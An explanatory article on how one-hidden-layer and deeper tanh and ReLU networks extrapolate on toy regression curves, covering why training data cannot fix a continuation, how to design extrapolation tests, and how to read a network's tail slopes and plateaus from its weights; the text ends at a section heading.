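# How small tanh and ReLU networks extrapolate, and what toy regression tests can show

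## What extrapolation is and why it is studied on simple curves

Extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the range of a model's training data. If someone fits a curve to measurements taken at inputs between −3 and 3, using the curve to predict the value at 6 is extrapolation, while using it to predict the value at 1.5 is interpolation. Neural networks, which are flexible functions with many adjustable numbers, usually interpolate well and often extrapolate badly. Much of what researchers know about these extrapolation failures comes from toy regression tasks, in which a small network with one input learns a curve the experimenter chose in advance, such as a line, a parabola or a sine wave.

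### The network, its training and its error

A feedforward network with one hidden layer and a single input x computes

f(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘx + bₘ)

Each of the m terms is a hidden unit. Unit j multiplies the input by a weight wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The output layer multiplies each unit's result by a weight aⱼ, sums them and adds a constant c. The network therefore has 3m + 1 adjustable numbers, or parameters, which comes to 1,537 for 512 units. The nonlinearity is essential because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the formula reduces to a straight line if σ leaves its input unchanged, no matter how many units there are.

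The ReLU activation is max(0, z), so each ReLU unit contributes a hinge that is flat on one side of x = −b/w and slopes on the other. The hyperbolic tangent activation, tanh(z), is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and is nearly straight around zero. Because of these shapes, a ReLU network follows a straight line far from the data, while a tanh network levels off.

Training starts from n example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = g(xᵢ) and g is the target, the true function. The usual measure of misfit is the mean squared error,

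L = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts with random parameters, computes the slope of L with respect to each one, moves each a small step in the direction that reduces L, and repeats these updates many times. For an output weight aⱼ, the slope is (2/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) σ(wⱼxᵢ + bⱼ). Each term in the sum comes from a training point, so if the training interval ends at 3, an error at x = 6 never enters the calculation, however large it is.

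*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of extrapolation error. Let D be the region that the training inputs come from, P a distribution of test inputs outside D, and ℓ a loss such as squared error. The extrapolation error of a model f on a target function g is the average of ℓ(f(x), g(x)) over inputs x drawn from P. It can be calculated only after P is chosen, and it can vary greatly with that choice. Suppose the target is x² and a model predicts 9 for every x above 3. Its mean squared error is 15.2 if the test inputs are spread evenly from 3 to 4, and 205.2 if they are spread evenly from 3 to 6.

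Definitions of what counts as outside the training data also differ a little. Warren Sarle, in his FAQ on neural networks, used "interpolation" only for cases more or less surrounded by nearby training cases. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, uses the convex hull of the training set as the boundary, which for a single input is the interval from the smallest training point to the largest. For a single input, the definitions disagree only when the training data have a gap. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, sampled training points from −5 to 5 but left out everything between −1 and 1. A prediction at 0 is then interpolation by the convex-hull rule and extrapolation by the definition of Xu and colleagues.

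### What universal approximation leaves open

The theorems behind neural networks' reputation for approximating any function guarantee a close fit only within a bounded region, so they don't imply that a large enough network will continue a curve correctly outside it. They date from around 1990, and Berzal (2026) collects them in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*. Funahashi's version covers any continuous activation that is bounded, increasing and not constant, including tanh. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with Non-Polynomial Activation Functions Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno and Schocken, 1991) requires a non-polynomial activation, a condition that ReLU also meets. Each theorem guarantees that, for every continuous target, every closed and bounded region K and every tolerance ε, some network with one hidden layer stays within ε of the target throughout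 K.

The restriction to a bounded region matters, as Zhao shows with a construction from threshold units. Each unit jumps from 0 to 1 at a chosen breakpoint, which a steep S-shaped unit can approximate. The breakpoints lie on a fine grid, and each unit adds the change in the target since the previous breakpoint, so the sum is a staircase that tracks the target. To stay within 0.1 of x² on the interval from −3 to 3, where the slope reaches 6, the staircase needs steps 1/60 wide and so about 360 units. From −6 to 6, the slope reaches 12 and the count rises to about 1,440. No finite number of units can track x² over the whole line, because the staircase is flat past its last breakpoint.

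Van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, showed that networks with one hidden layer can approximate, to any tolerance on the entire real line, every continuous function that fades to zero in both directions, such as the bell curve exp(−x²). They cannot do so for sin x or eˣ without an activation tailored to those functions. Van Nuland also notes that the ordinary universal approximation theorems do not rule out errors that grow exponentially with the size of the input.

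Even inside a bounded region, the theorems concern which networks exist, and Berzal is explicit that they guarantee nothing about whether gradient descent will find the right parameters. A hand-built example shows the gap. The network

f(x) = 238.11 − 156.32 [tanh(1 + 0.1x) + tanh(1 − 0.1x)]

has only two hidden units. It stays within 0.08 of x² all the way from −3 to 3, and at x = 6 it gives 34.6, close to the true 36. So a tiny tanh network that extrapolates a parabola tolerably well for some distance does exist. It works by magnifying the slight curvature of tanh over a short stretch, which is why its output weights are so large; shrinking the factor 0.1 improves the match, but the weights grow with the inverse square of that factor. Cardell and colleagues (1994), in *Why Some Feedforward Networks Cannot Learn Some Polynomials*, reported this kind of trouble in fitted networks: the estimated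 parameters become unbounded and follow no unique pattern. Nothing in the training loss singles out the hand-built solution from other networks that fit the same interval equally well.

### Why the data cannot choose a continuation

The difficulty has nothing to do with neural networks in particular. Take the target x² and seven training points, at the integers from −3 to 3. Now let P(x) be the product of (x − k) for k from −3 to 3,

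P(x) = (x + 3)(x + 2)(x + 1) x (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

and consider x² + 0.001 P(x). At each of the seven training inputs one factor of P is zero, so the new function passes through all seven points exactly. Between them it strays from x² by less than 0.1. At x = 6 the product is 9·8·7·6·5·4·3 = 181,440, and the new function gives about 217 instead of 36.

| x | x² | x² + 0.001 P(x) | Two-unit tanh network |
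|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 2.67 | 7.13 | 7.03 | 7.09 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 8.93 |
| 4 | 16 | 21.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 36 | 217.4 | 34.6 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,235,991 | 201.6 |

The number 0.001 is arbitrary. If we replace it with a constant q, the value at 6 is 36 + 181,440q, so we can get any value there by choosing q. For example, q = −0.0002 brings it down to roughly zero while barely moving the curve inside the interval. More generally, Yousefzadeh states that once the degree is high enough, infinitely many polynomials nearly coincide inside the data region and differ outside it.

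More data from the same interval would not determine how the function behaves outside it, because the same trick works for any finite set of training inputs, with a longer product. Two polynomials that agree exactly along a whole interval do agree everywhere, but that requires exact agreement at infinitely many points. With a tolerance of 0.1, every column of the table is still allowed.

Most people shown the seven points would still answer 36, because x² is simpler. That preference is sensible, but it does not come from the points. Seven points determine a polynomial of degree six or less, so someone who allows only those polynomials will get x². If they also allow degree seven, the points no longer determine the answer, so x² follows from the points only because of the limit on the degree. Inductive bias is whatever, apart from the data, decides which of the many fitting functions a learning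 method returns. Any continuation beyond the data comes from this bias.

The inductive bias of a neural network has several sources, including its starting parameters. Suppose a hidden unit, a·max(0, x − 4), is added to any ReLU network that fits the seven points. The unit outputs zero at every training input, so the fit does not change, but it adds 2a to the prediction at x = 6. Gradient descent leaves the unit at its random starting values, because the gradient for a multiplies each error by the unit's output at that training point, which is zero, and the gradients for the unit's own weight and bias are also zero. Two runs on identical data can therefore reach the same training loss but predict different values at x = 6 only because their starting parameters differ.

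Xu and colleagues argue that even though networks are very flexible, their behavior outside the training data is not arbitrary, because gradient descent constrains which function a network learns. Theory and experiment are needed to determine how strong those constraints are and which functions they favor.

### Why experimenters use toy tasks

Measuring extrapolation error requires the true value g(x) outside the training region, which is unknown in most practical problems. When the experimenter chooses g, they can compute it without noise at any x. With one input and one output, they can also plot the entire learned function alongside g. The plot shows differences that an average error can hide. For example, a curve that flattens too early and one that continues in a straight line can have the same mean squared error.

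A single training run is weak evidence, as the silent ReLU unit shows, but small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can repeat the run many times. Ziyin and colleagues ran each of their settings 21 times and plotted the median prediction with a band around it. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports errors averaged over 100 networks for each activation, trained on numbers between −5 and 5 and tested on numbers between −20 and 20.

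The task in that experiment was the identity function, y = x, chosen for its simplicity. Many of the networks could represent it exactly. Two ReLU units are enough, since max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. When these networks failed outside the training range, the researchers could attribute the failure to the solution reached in training rather than to a limit of the architecture. They could not have separated these two explanations on a messy real-world target.

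Toy tasks also let an experimenter change one factor and hold the rest constant. Ziyin and colleagues compared activation functions on four targets (a line, a tanh curve, a sine wave and a parabola), keeping a single hidden layer of 512 units throughout. In *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Browne (2002) kept the identity function as the task and varied how the network received its input, which markedly affected extrapolation.

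### Early work on networks and on people

Work on extrapolation in neural networks goes back to about 1990, when Kramer and Leonard found that feedforward networks behaved oddly in a fault-diagnosis application. In *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, Barnard and Wessels (1992) attributed this behaviour to a mismatch between application and technique rather than a deficiency in the network, since some applications require extrapolation as well as interpolation. Haley and Soloway published *Extrapolation limitations of multilayer feedforward neural networks* the same year. Xu and colleagues cite both 1992 papers as early demonstrations that such networks fail to extrapolate simple polynomials. This is a loose summary of Barnard and Wessels, whose abstract concerns classifiers and ends by defending the method.

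Practitioners knew about the underdetermination problem by then. In a Usenet discussion in July 1993, Henry Choy asked how anyone could be sure that a network taught cos x between −π and π would give cos x elsewhere. Bill Armstrong (1993) replied, "You can't." He thought the best hope outside the interval was a constant −1, the value of the cosine at both ends. A 2025 survey, *Hadamard product in deep learning*, still lists when and how a network extrapolates among the things researchers need to understand.

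Meanwhile, psychologists were testing people on the same problem. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) had 108 undergraduates learn by trial and error how the length of one bar on a screen depended on the length of another. The hidden rule was linear, exponential or quadratic. The input scale ran from 0 to 100, but all 200 training trials used inputs between 30 and 70. The students then completed 45 trials without feedback, a third of them inside the training range and the rest below or above it.

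On new inputs inside the training range, the participants were off by 3.2 units on average, on a response scale of 250. Outside it, their answers moved in roughly the right direction but were consistently too low for the line and too high for the other two curves. On the quadratic, even those who extrapolated at both ends gave average answers of 62.6 and 81.0 at the extremes of the scale, where the true curve falls almost to zero. The number of different inputs a participant had seen (8, 20 or 50) made no reliable difference. The model that best reproduced the pattern combined remembered examples with straight-line extrapolation from them, so people, too, seem to have a bias that did not come from the data. A Purdue doctoral thesis, *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, similarly reports that participants relied on prior knowledge when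 they extrapolated, even after learning the training curve very well.

Individuals also differed in ways the averages didn't show. Of the 36 people who learned the quadratic, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five only at the low end, and two not at all. Those two kept repeating answers they had learned in training. DeLosh and colleagues say these differences would not have shown up in the training trials or on the new inputs between 30 and 70.

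## Designing the test: target, training interval and error measure

Anyone testing extrapolation on a toy curve has to choose the target, the training interval, the test window, the input scaling, the network size, the stopping rule, the number of random seeds and the error measure. Moving the end of either the training interval or the test window can change the score tenfold or more, even if the network continues its curve in the same way every time.

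### Target and training interval

The first consideration in choosing a target is whether the network could be right outside the training interval at all. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) distinguish two conditions for exact extrapolation in *Exactness at Inference*. The network must be able to compute the target exactly, which for ReLU means the target is made of straight pieces, and the training data must show every piece. The absolute value |x| meets both conditions if the training interval extends to both sides of zero. A sawtooth with fifty teeth meets only the first if the data cover three of them. A parabola fails the first, so a ReLU network will be wrong about it far enough outside the interval, and a test can only measure how soon and by how much.

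Of the usual targets, a line or |x| shows whether training works. For a parabola, the experimenter can calculate the error of a straight continuation by hand. A sine stays between −1 and 1, so a network that levels off within that range is never wrong by more than 2, but only a network that repeats the wave stays accurate far outside the training interval. A tanh curve suits tanh networks, which can represent it exactly.

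Some targets closely match another candidate function on the training interval. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, paired x² with 4^(x−1) on the interval from 1 to 2, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two curves meet at both ends and differ by less than 0.27 in between, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably any method can tell such a pair apart. If the curves have a root-mean-square difference of ε on the interval and each of n observations has noise of standard deviation σ, no method can identify the true curve with a probability above Φ(√n ε / 2σ) whichever curve is true, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ε is about 0.19, so 95% reliability takes at least 13 points. With fewer, the data are too limited for that reliability, and a wrong choice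 can't fairly be blamed on the network. Without noise, a single point between the ends is enough to distinguish this pair.

The end of the training interval affects the extrapolation error because a ReLU network usually continues for a while along the slope it has at the edge. Suppose the target is sin x and the continuation is perfectly straight. If training ends at 2π, where the sine crosses zero with slope 1, the network follows the line x − 2π and predicts 6.28 at 4π, where the true value is 0. If training ends at 3π/2, where the sine is at its minimum and has slope 0, the network predicts a constant −1, which is never off by more than 2.

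Over the first full period past the edge of the training interval, the mean squared error is 15.7 when training ends at 2π and 1.5 when it ends at 3π/2. Both networks continue in a straight line past the edge, so the lower error doesn't show that one learned the wave better. Both also do worse than always predicting zero, which has an error of 0.5, the average of sin²x over a whole period. It is safer to repeat the test with training intervals that end at a peak, at a zero crossing and somewhere in between.

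The training points should also reach both ends of the interval. If n points fall at random on an interval of length 6, the last one lies on average 6/(n + 1) short of the end, or 0.55 for 10 points. Evenly spaced points that include both ends avoid this gap. There should also be enough points. When Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units on x² from −3 to 3, the error inside the interval fell from 0.399 with 5 points to 0.052 with 150.

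### The test window

Suppose that a network has learned x² on the interval from −3 to 3 and continues along the tangent at 3, which is 6x − 9. Its error at x is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²

and averaging the square of this over a window from 3 to 3 + L gives a mean squared error of L⁴/5. The table compares the tangent with two constants: 9, the value at the edge, and 3, the average of x² over the training interval.

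| Test window | Tangent, 6x − 9 | Constant 9 | Constant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 (L = 1) | 0.2 | 15.2 | 91.2 |
| 3 to 6 (L = 3) | 16.2 | 205.2 | 385.2 |
| 3 to 12 (L = 9) | 1,312.2 | 4,471.2 | 5,155.2 |

Tripling the window multiplies the tangent's error by 81, so an extrapolation score means little unless the window is reported. The window also changes how predictions compare with each other. The constant 9 has 76 times the tangent's error in the shortest window, but only 3.4 times in the longest.

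Squared error is also concentrated at the far end of the test window. In the window from 3 to 6, the last third contributes 87% of the tangent's total. Averaging over several windows does not fix this. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, give one error per curve, averaged across window sizes. If the window lengths L are in the ratio 1:2:3:4, as in the paper's electricity experiment, and the error grows as L⁴, the longest window supplies 72% of the average. It is better to fix three or four windows in advance and report the error for each, or to plot the error against distance from the edge of the training interval. Short windows measure behaviour near the edge, and long ones mostly measure the tail slope or the plateau. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) reports the window along with the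 score. A ReLU network predicting how far soil settles had a root mean squared error of 104 mm over years 2 to 10, and an error of 190 mm at year 10.

The test window should begin at the edge of the training interval, leaving out the interval itself. Xu and colleagues define extrapolation error that way, but for their nonlinear targets they trained on, for example, −1 to 1 and drew test inputs from −2 to 2. With a single input, half of those test points lie inside the training range, so if the fit there is good, the reported average is about half the true extrapolation error. With eight inputs, only one test point in 256 falls inside, so the overlap hardly matters.

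### Scaling, network size and stopping rule

Large raw inputs, such as calendar years, make training difficult, so experimenters usually shift and rescale them. The shift and scale should be computed from the training points alone. If they are computed from all the data, extending the test window from 6 to 60 squeezes the training points together and changes what the network learns from them. Any scaling of the outputs should also use only the training points. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, divided each signal by a constant that brought all its values over the evaluation range between −1 and 1. This is harmless for a pure wave, whose highest and lowest values already occur in the training data, but for a wave on top of a rising trend, the constant depends on values that the network is supposed to predict.

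Learning a curve on the interval from 0 to 6 is also a different test from learning the same curve shifted to −3 to 3, because the neural tangent kernel of ReLU networks is not invariant to such shifts, as Kim (2025) points out in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*. This kernel is a similarity measure between inputs that describes how very wide networks learn. A write-up should state the interval as the network received it. Ziyin and colleagues rescaled the horizontal axis of their plots so that the training data run from −1 to 1, but the plots don't show whether they also rescaled the network's inputs.

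The network needs enough hidden units to fit the target inside the interval. Rocha and colleagues calculate that a ReLU network with straight pieces of width h has a largest error of at least f″h²/16, where f″ is the target's second derivative. For x² on the interval from −3 to 3, n equal pieces leave an error of at least 4.5/n². Getting within 0.01 takes 22 pieces and therefore at least 21 hidden units, since each unit adds at most one kink. The networks that Rocha and colleagues trained had errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times the lower bound, so it is sensible to use several times the minimum number of units. Their main comparison used 64. With a single hidden layer, the experimenter can work out the network's behaviour from the weights, but deeper networks are closer to those used in practice. Xu and colleagues varied depth and width, with two or four layers and widths of 64, 128 and 512.

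A fixed number of training steps is the simplest stopping rule, but it may stop a slow-learning network before it has fitted the data. Ziyin and colleagues trained until the loss of every method had stopped falling. Xu and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest error on separate validation points from the training range, as did Madsen and Johansen (2019) in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*. None of these rules uses the test window. Stopping at the lowest test error uses the test data to choose the model, which makes the measured error too low.

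Validation points from inside the training interval don't help much in choosing between models that differ mainly outside it. Aguilar and colleagues therefore scored candidates on a strip just past the training data. With this method, they chose the right one of four input encodings for a sine in all 300 trials, compared with 81.3% of trials using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out points from within the interval. An experimenter who selects models on such a strip should start the test window beyond it.

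### Random seeds

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed an anecdote. For n seeds, it gives the usual interval for the average score, the mean ± t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs and t is about 2 unless n is small. For skewed scores, it recommends the bootstrap, which recomputes the average on many random resamples of the runs. Extrapolation scores are easily skewed because one network with a steep tail slope can dominate the mean. A median with a band around it is less sensitive to such a run.

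A few seeds give only a rough estimate of a network's success rate. When all n runs succeed, the lower end of the standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is n/(n + 3.84), which is 57% for 5 seeds, 85% for 21 and 96% for 100. Madsen and Johansen trained one network design on multiplication with 100 seeds, and 31% of the runs succeeded, with an interval from 23% to 41%. Any single run would have looked like a clear failure or a clear success. The seed can also affect where a network succeeds. *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension* (2022) reports ten runs per architecture on an arithmetic task, and the region in which a transformer extrapolated correctly changed from seed to seed.

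More seeds do not reduce every kind of uncertainty. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two agents in a simulated grid world. Measuring the gap between them to within five percentage points took 21 seeds for a claim about a fixed set of test maps but 178 for a claim about maps in general, where adding maps would have helped more than adding seeds. Similarly, results from a hundred seeds on sin x apply only to sin x, so a claim about waves in general needs tests at several frequencies and phases.

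### The error measure

Mean squared error matches the training loss, and its square root has the units of the target. Both are hard to compare across windows, so Xu and colleagues also report the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the true value at that point. This works for x² beyond 3 but not for a sine, because the ratio grows without bound where the sine approaches zero. Aguilar and colleagues avoid this by dividing the average absolute error by the average absolute value of the target. Always predicting zero scores 100% on this measure, so their tanh network's score of 156% on a sine is worse than predicting zero.

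A pass mark is an alternative when an exact answer exists. Madsen and Johansen took the ideal weights for an arithmetic task, shifted each by 0.00001, and used the resulting error on the extrapolation range as the threshold for success. Failed runs then no longer dominate the average, and the success rate is easy to interpret. However, a pass mark discards information, and *Memory or a Clock?* finds a yes-or-no verdict on learning much harder to measure reliably than an average score. A pass mark that strict is also useless for a ReLU network on x², since every run would fail. Even within one field, evaluation methods vary. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) finds that papers on arithmetic networks evaluate them in different ways, and calls for a standard task.

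A small frequency error can also produce a large mean squared error on a periodic target. If a predicted wave starts in step with the target but its frequency is 5% too high, it is upside down ten periods later. Its mean squared error there is about 2, four times that of predicting zero. Belcak and Wattenhofer therefore recompute the error after stretching or shifting the prediction slightly, and keep the smallest value. This helps diagnose what went wrong, but it fits a parameter to the test data, so the uncorrected error should also be reported. They also intended to give distant points less weight, but their printed formula gives them more because it multiplies each error by a positive power of the distance. The formula should therefore be checked before reuse.

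### Controls and baselines

Before interpreting the extrapolation, the experimenter should check the fit inside the interval on a fine grid, including points between the training inputs and close to the edge. The slope at the edge needs a separate check, because a fit with a small error in value can have a larger error in slope. For example, if a ReLU network joins points on x² with 13 linear pieces of equal width between −3 and 3, its error inside the interval is at most 0.054. However, its last piece has slope 5.54, while x² has slope 6 at x = 3. At x = 6, the network gives 25.6, while the tangent gives 27.

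A positive control is a target that the network should be able to extrapolate. For ReLU this is a line, or |x| with the kink well inside the training interval, on which Rocha and colleagues expect essentially zero error. If the same code, optimiser and stopping rule fail on the line, a failure on x² is no evidence about parabolas. The line is the easier control, because Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated sums of absolute values only with suitable settings, so a failure on |x| may just mean poor tuning. A tanh network cannot continue a line indefinitely, so its control should be a tanh curve, with a training interval wide enough to include where the curve levels off.

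The scoring code also needs a control. It should return errors of 0.2, 16.2 and 1,312.2 for the windows in the table when it scores the formula 6x − 9 in place of a network.

Every test should include at least two baselines: a constant and a straight line continued from the edge of the training interval. The constant can be either the last training value or the optimal constant solution, which under squared error is the average of the training targets. A network that cannot beat these baselines has learned nothing useful about the region outside the training interval. A low-degree polynomial is a third baseline worth including. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026), polynomial regression had between a half and a twentieth of the relative error of every neural network tried on two physics problems. Dakhmouche and Gorji note that, over long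 ranges, simple linear or seasonal models have also beaten forecasting networks with hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Common mistakes and their signs

- Underfitting can pass for failed extrapolation. The sign is a high training error, or a curve that leaves the target before the edge. When Ziyin and colleagues fitted weekly temperatures on an island, their tanh and ReLU networks failed to fit even the training data, so the poor forecasts do not show how a well-fitted network would have continued.
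- A result may rest on one seed. The plot then has a single curve with no band, or the table has a score with no spread. "Best of ten runs" is the same mistake if the experimenter picked the best run by its test error.
- The experimenter may have chosen the window after seeing the plot. Suspect this if the window ends at an odd place or differs between models without a reason. For a sine with training up to 2π, the straight continuation beats a prediction of zero in every window shorter than about 2.5 and loses in every longer one, so either conclusion is there for the taking.
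- The scaling may have used test data. After scaling to the range from 0 to 1, the training inputs should fill that range; if they stop at 0.5, the test inputs helped to set the scale. Another sign is that retraining with a longer test window, but the same seed, changes the prediction at a fixed x.
- A periodic feature may have slipped into the input, for example as the hour of the day or as sin x. Aguilar and colleagues gave a network sin x and cos x instead of x, and its error on the sine outside the training interval fell from 156% to 0.3%. Every test input then coincides with a point on the circle that the training data already cover, so the network is interpolating. The sign is an error that does not grow with distance. To confirm it, compare the values of each feature in the test set with those in the training set.

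## Reading a network's far behaviour from its weights

The weights of a trained network determine its output at every input, so anyone who has them can work out the network's far behaviour without running a test. This takes a few sums for a network with one hidden layer, while a deeper network requires repeating the same reasoning layer by layer.

### One hidden layer of ReLU units

In the network f(x) = c + Σ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ), a unit with a positive input weight is on to the right of its kink at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ and off to the left. For a negative input weight the sides are reversed. Beyond the rightmost kink, only the units with positive input weights are on, so the network is a straight line:

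f(x) = A₊x + B₊ + c, where A₊ = Σ aⱼwⱼ and B₊ = Σ aⱼbⱼ over the units with wⱼ > 0

A₊ is the right tail slope. The left tail slope, A₋, is the same sum over the units with negative input weights. A unit whose input weight is zero has no kink and adds the constant aⱼ max(0, bⱼ).

Take a network with three units:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 3 ReLU(−x − 2) + ReLU(0.5x + 1)

The first unit has its kink at 1, and the other two have theirs at −2. The first and third have positive input weights, so the right tail slope is 2·1 + 1·0.5 = 2.5 and the constant is 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1. Above x = 1 the network therefore outputs 2.5x − 1. Only the second unit has a negative input weight, so it alone determines the output below x = −2, which is −3x − 6. Between the kinks only the third unit is active, and the network outputs 0.5x + 1.

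This arithmetic is easy to check. From left to right, the slope increases by aⱼ|wⱼ| at each kink, whatever the sign of wⱼ. The two tail slopes must therefore differ by Σ aⱼ|wⱼ|, which here is 2 + 3 + 0.5 = 5.5, the difference between 2.5 and −3.

The training interval does not appear in any of these formulas. The tail starts at the outermost kink, which can lie a long way from the data. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| everywhere, while

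10 − ReLU(x + 10) + 2 ReLU(x)

equals |x| only for x above −10. Both fit |x| perfectly on the interval from −3 to 3, and both continue it perfectly as far as −10. Below that, the second network stays at 10 because it has no unit with a negative input weight. A test window ending at −6 would give both a perfect score, so it is worth listing the kinks as well as computing the slopes.

The tail slope also has to be corrected for any rescaling of the data. If the network received (x − μ)/s and its output is multiplied by t to return to the original units, the slope in the original units is t/s times the slope computed from the weights. For example, if the years 1950 to 2000 were scaled to run from −1 to 1, s is 25. If the outputs were left unscaled (t = 1), a computed slope of 2.5 is then a rise of 0.1 per year.

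### One hidden layer of tanh units

Far to the right, a tanh unit with a positive input weight approaches +1 and one with a negative input weight approaches −1. Let S₊ be the sum of the output weights aⱼ over the units with positive input weights, and S₋ the sum over those with negative ones. The network then levels off at

c + S₊ − S₋ on the right, and c − S₊ + S₋ on the left

If every input weight is nonzero, the plateaus do not depend on the biases bⱼ, and the constant c lies midway between them. A unit with zero input weight adds aⱼ tanh(bⱼ) to both plateaus. In the two-unit network that approximated x² earlier, S₊ and S₋ cancel, so both plateaus equal the constant, 238.11. The curve comes within 1 of that value only beyond about x = 39.

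A tanh network can approach its plateau slowly, as f(x) = 4 tanh(0.5x) + 3 tanh(0.1x) approaches its right plateau of 7.

| x | 4 tanh(0.5x) | 3 tanh(0.1x) | f(x) | Distance below the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.62 | 0.87 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| 6 | 3.98 | 1.61 | 5.59 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 4.00 | 2.99 | 6.99 | 0.01 |

By x = 6 the first unit has almost finished rising, and nearly all of the remaining climb comes from the second. A tanh unit is within 1% of its limit once |wx + b| reaches 2.65. With no bias, this happens at x = 5.3 for an input weight of 0.5, at 26.5 for 0.1 and at 265 for 0.01. If the training data ended at x = 3, a test window from 3 to 6 would show the curve still climbing, and the plateau would be visible only in a much longer window.

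If we change the sign of the second output weight, the network becomes f(x) = 4 tanh(0.5x) − 3 tanh(0.1x). Its output is about 2.75 at x = 3, peaks shortly afterwards and then falls towards 1. A slow unit can therefore either keep the output rising outside the data or make it turn back.

The graph of a tanh unit with a small enough input weight looks almost straight near zero. For example, 100 tanh(0.01x) stays within 0.001 of x for x between −3 and 3. It gives 29.1 at x = 30 and 99.5 at x = 300, close to its limit of 100. Someone who tested this network only up to x = 30 could reasonably conclude that it had learned to continue a line.

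Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that tanh and sigmoid networks approach their plateaus exponentially fast. For a single tanh unit, the remaining gap is at most 2|a| exp(−2|wx + b|), so it shrinks roughly tenfold each time x increases by 1.15/|w|. The proof uses the border of the training domain only as the point from which to measure distance, so it does not support their summary that the network converges to a constant as it approaches the border. The rate also depends on the input weights. With a weight of 0.01, x must increase by about 115 for each tenfold reduction.

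### Networks of any depth

Ziyin and colleagues proved that depth does not change either kind of tail. Their theorems cover feedforward networks of any fixed depth and width, and describe how the output behaves as the input zu moves outward, where u is a fixed direction and z is a growing distance.

- For a ReLU network, there are a matrix W and a vector b, depending only on u, such that f(zu) − (zWu + b) tends to zero as z grows.
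- For a tanh network, there is a constant vector v, depending only on u, such that f(zu) tends to v.

With one input there are only two directions, so the theorems give one line or one plateau on each side.

The proof for ReLU is by induction on the number of layers. The sums above prove the case of one hidden layer. Suppose that far enough out, every output of the first n layers follows a straight line in z. Each unit in the next layer receives a weighted sum of these lines plus a bias, which is also a straight line. If that line rises, the unit eventually stays on and outputs the line unchanged. If it falls, the unit eventually stays off and outputs zero. If it is flat, the unit outputs a constant. Each output therefore eventually follows a straight line, so the claim holds for n + 1 layers.

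The proof mistakenly gives the line's constant term as W_u b₁ + b₂. The correct term is the output weights times the biases of the units that are on, plus the output constant, which gives the −1 for the three-unit network above.

Deeper networks can change course outside the data even if all the kinks in their first layer lie inside it. Let u = ReLU(x − 1) be the only unit in the first layer, and let

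f(x) = ReLU(2u − 30) + ReLU(10 − u)

This network equals 10 up to x = 1 and then falls with slope −1 until it reaches zero at x = 11. It stays at zero until x = 16, and from there it rises as 2x − 32. If the training data ended at x = 3, the curve would be falling there, yet its right tail slope is +2. The second layer creates the bends at x = 11 and x = 16, where the inputs to its units cross zero.

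To find the tail of a deep ReLU network, one can run it at a very large x and record which units are on. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give an explicit formula for the slope. It is the product of the weight matrices, from the last layer back to the first, with each hidden layer's rows set to zero for the units that are off. They also show that the tail is exactly straight beyond some finite point, whereas the theorem of Ziyin and colleagues gives only a limit. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear on each. A straight path outward from the origin can't re-enter a convex region it has left, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region.

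An even easier way to find the slope is to compute (f(2T) − f(T))/T for a large T and check that the result is the same at 10T. The step should be as large as T because single-precision numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so a slope measured there over a step of 1 would be unreliable.

In a tanh network, the first layer's units approach +1 or −1 as the input grows in magnitude. Because tanh is continuous, the outputs of all later layers approach constants too, so no induction is needed. Dakhmouche and Gorji's proof shows how to compute the plateau by replacing the first layer's outputs with their limits of ±1 and passing these through the remaining layers. It also covers first-layer units with an input weight of zero, which Ziyin and colleagues overlook.

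As an example, take a first layer with the units tanh(0.5x) and tanh(0.1x), and let

f(x) = 5 tanh(tanh(0.5x) + tanh(0.1x) − 1.5)

On the right, both inner units approach 1, and the plateau is 5 tanh(0.5) = 2.31. On the left, they approach −1, and the plateau is 5 tanh(−3.5) = −4.99. Only the first layer saturates, so the second-layer bias affects the plateau heights, and the output constant of zero is no longer midway between them.

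These results give the form of a network's output far from the training data for any set of weights, but they do not determine which weights training produces. Xu and colleagues point out that we cannot tell whether a ReLU network will be accurate near the training data just from knowing that it eventually becomes linear.

### Why neither kind can continue a wave for ever

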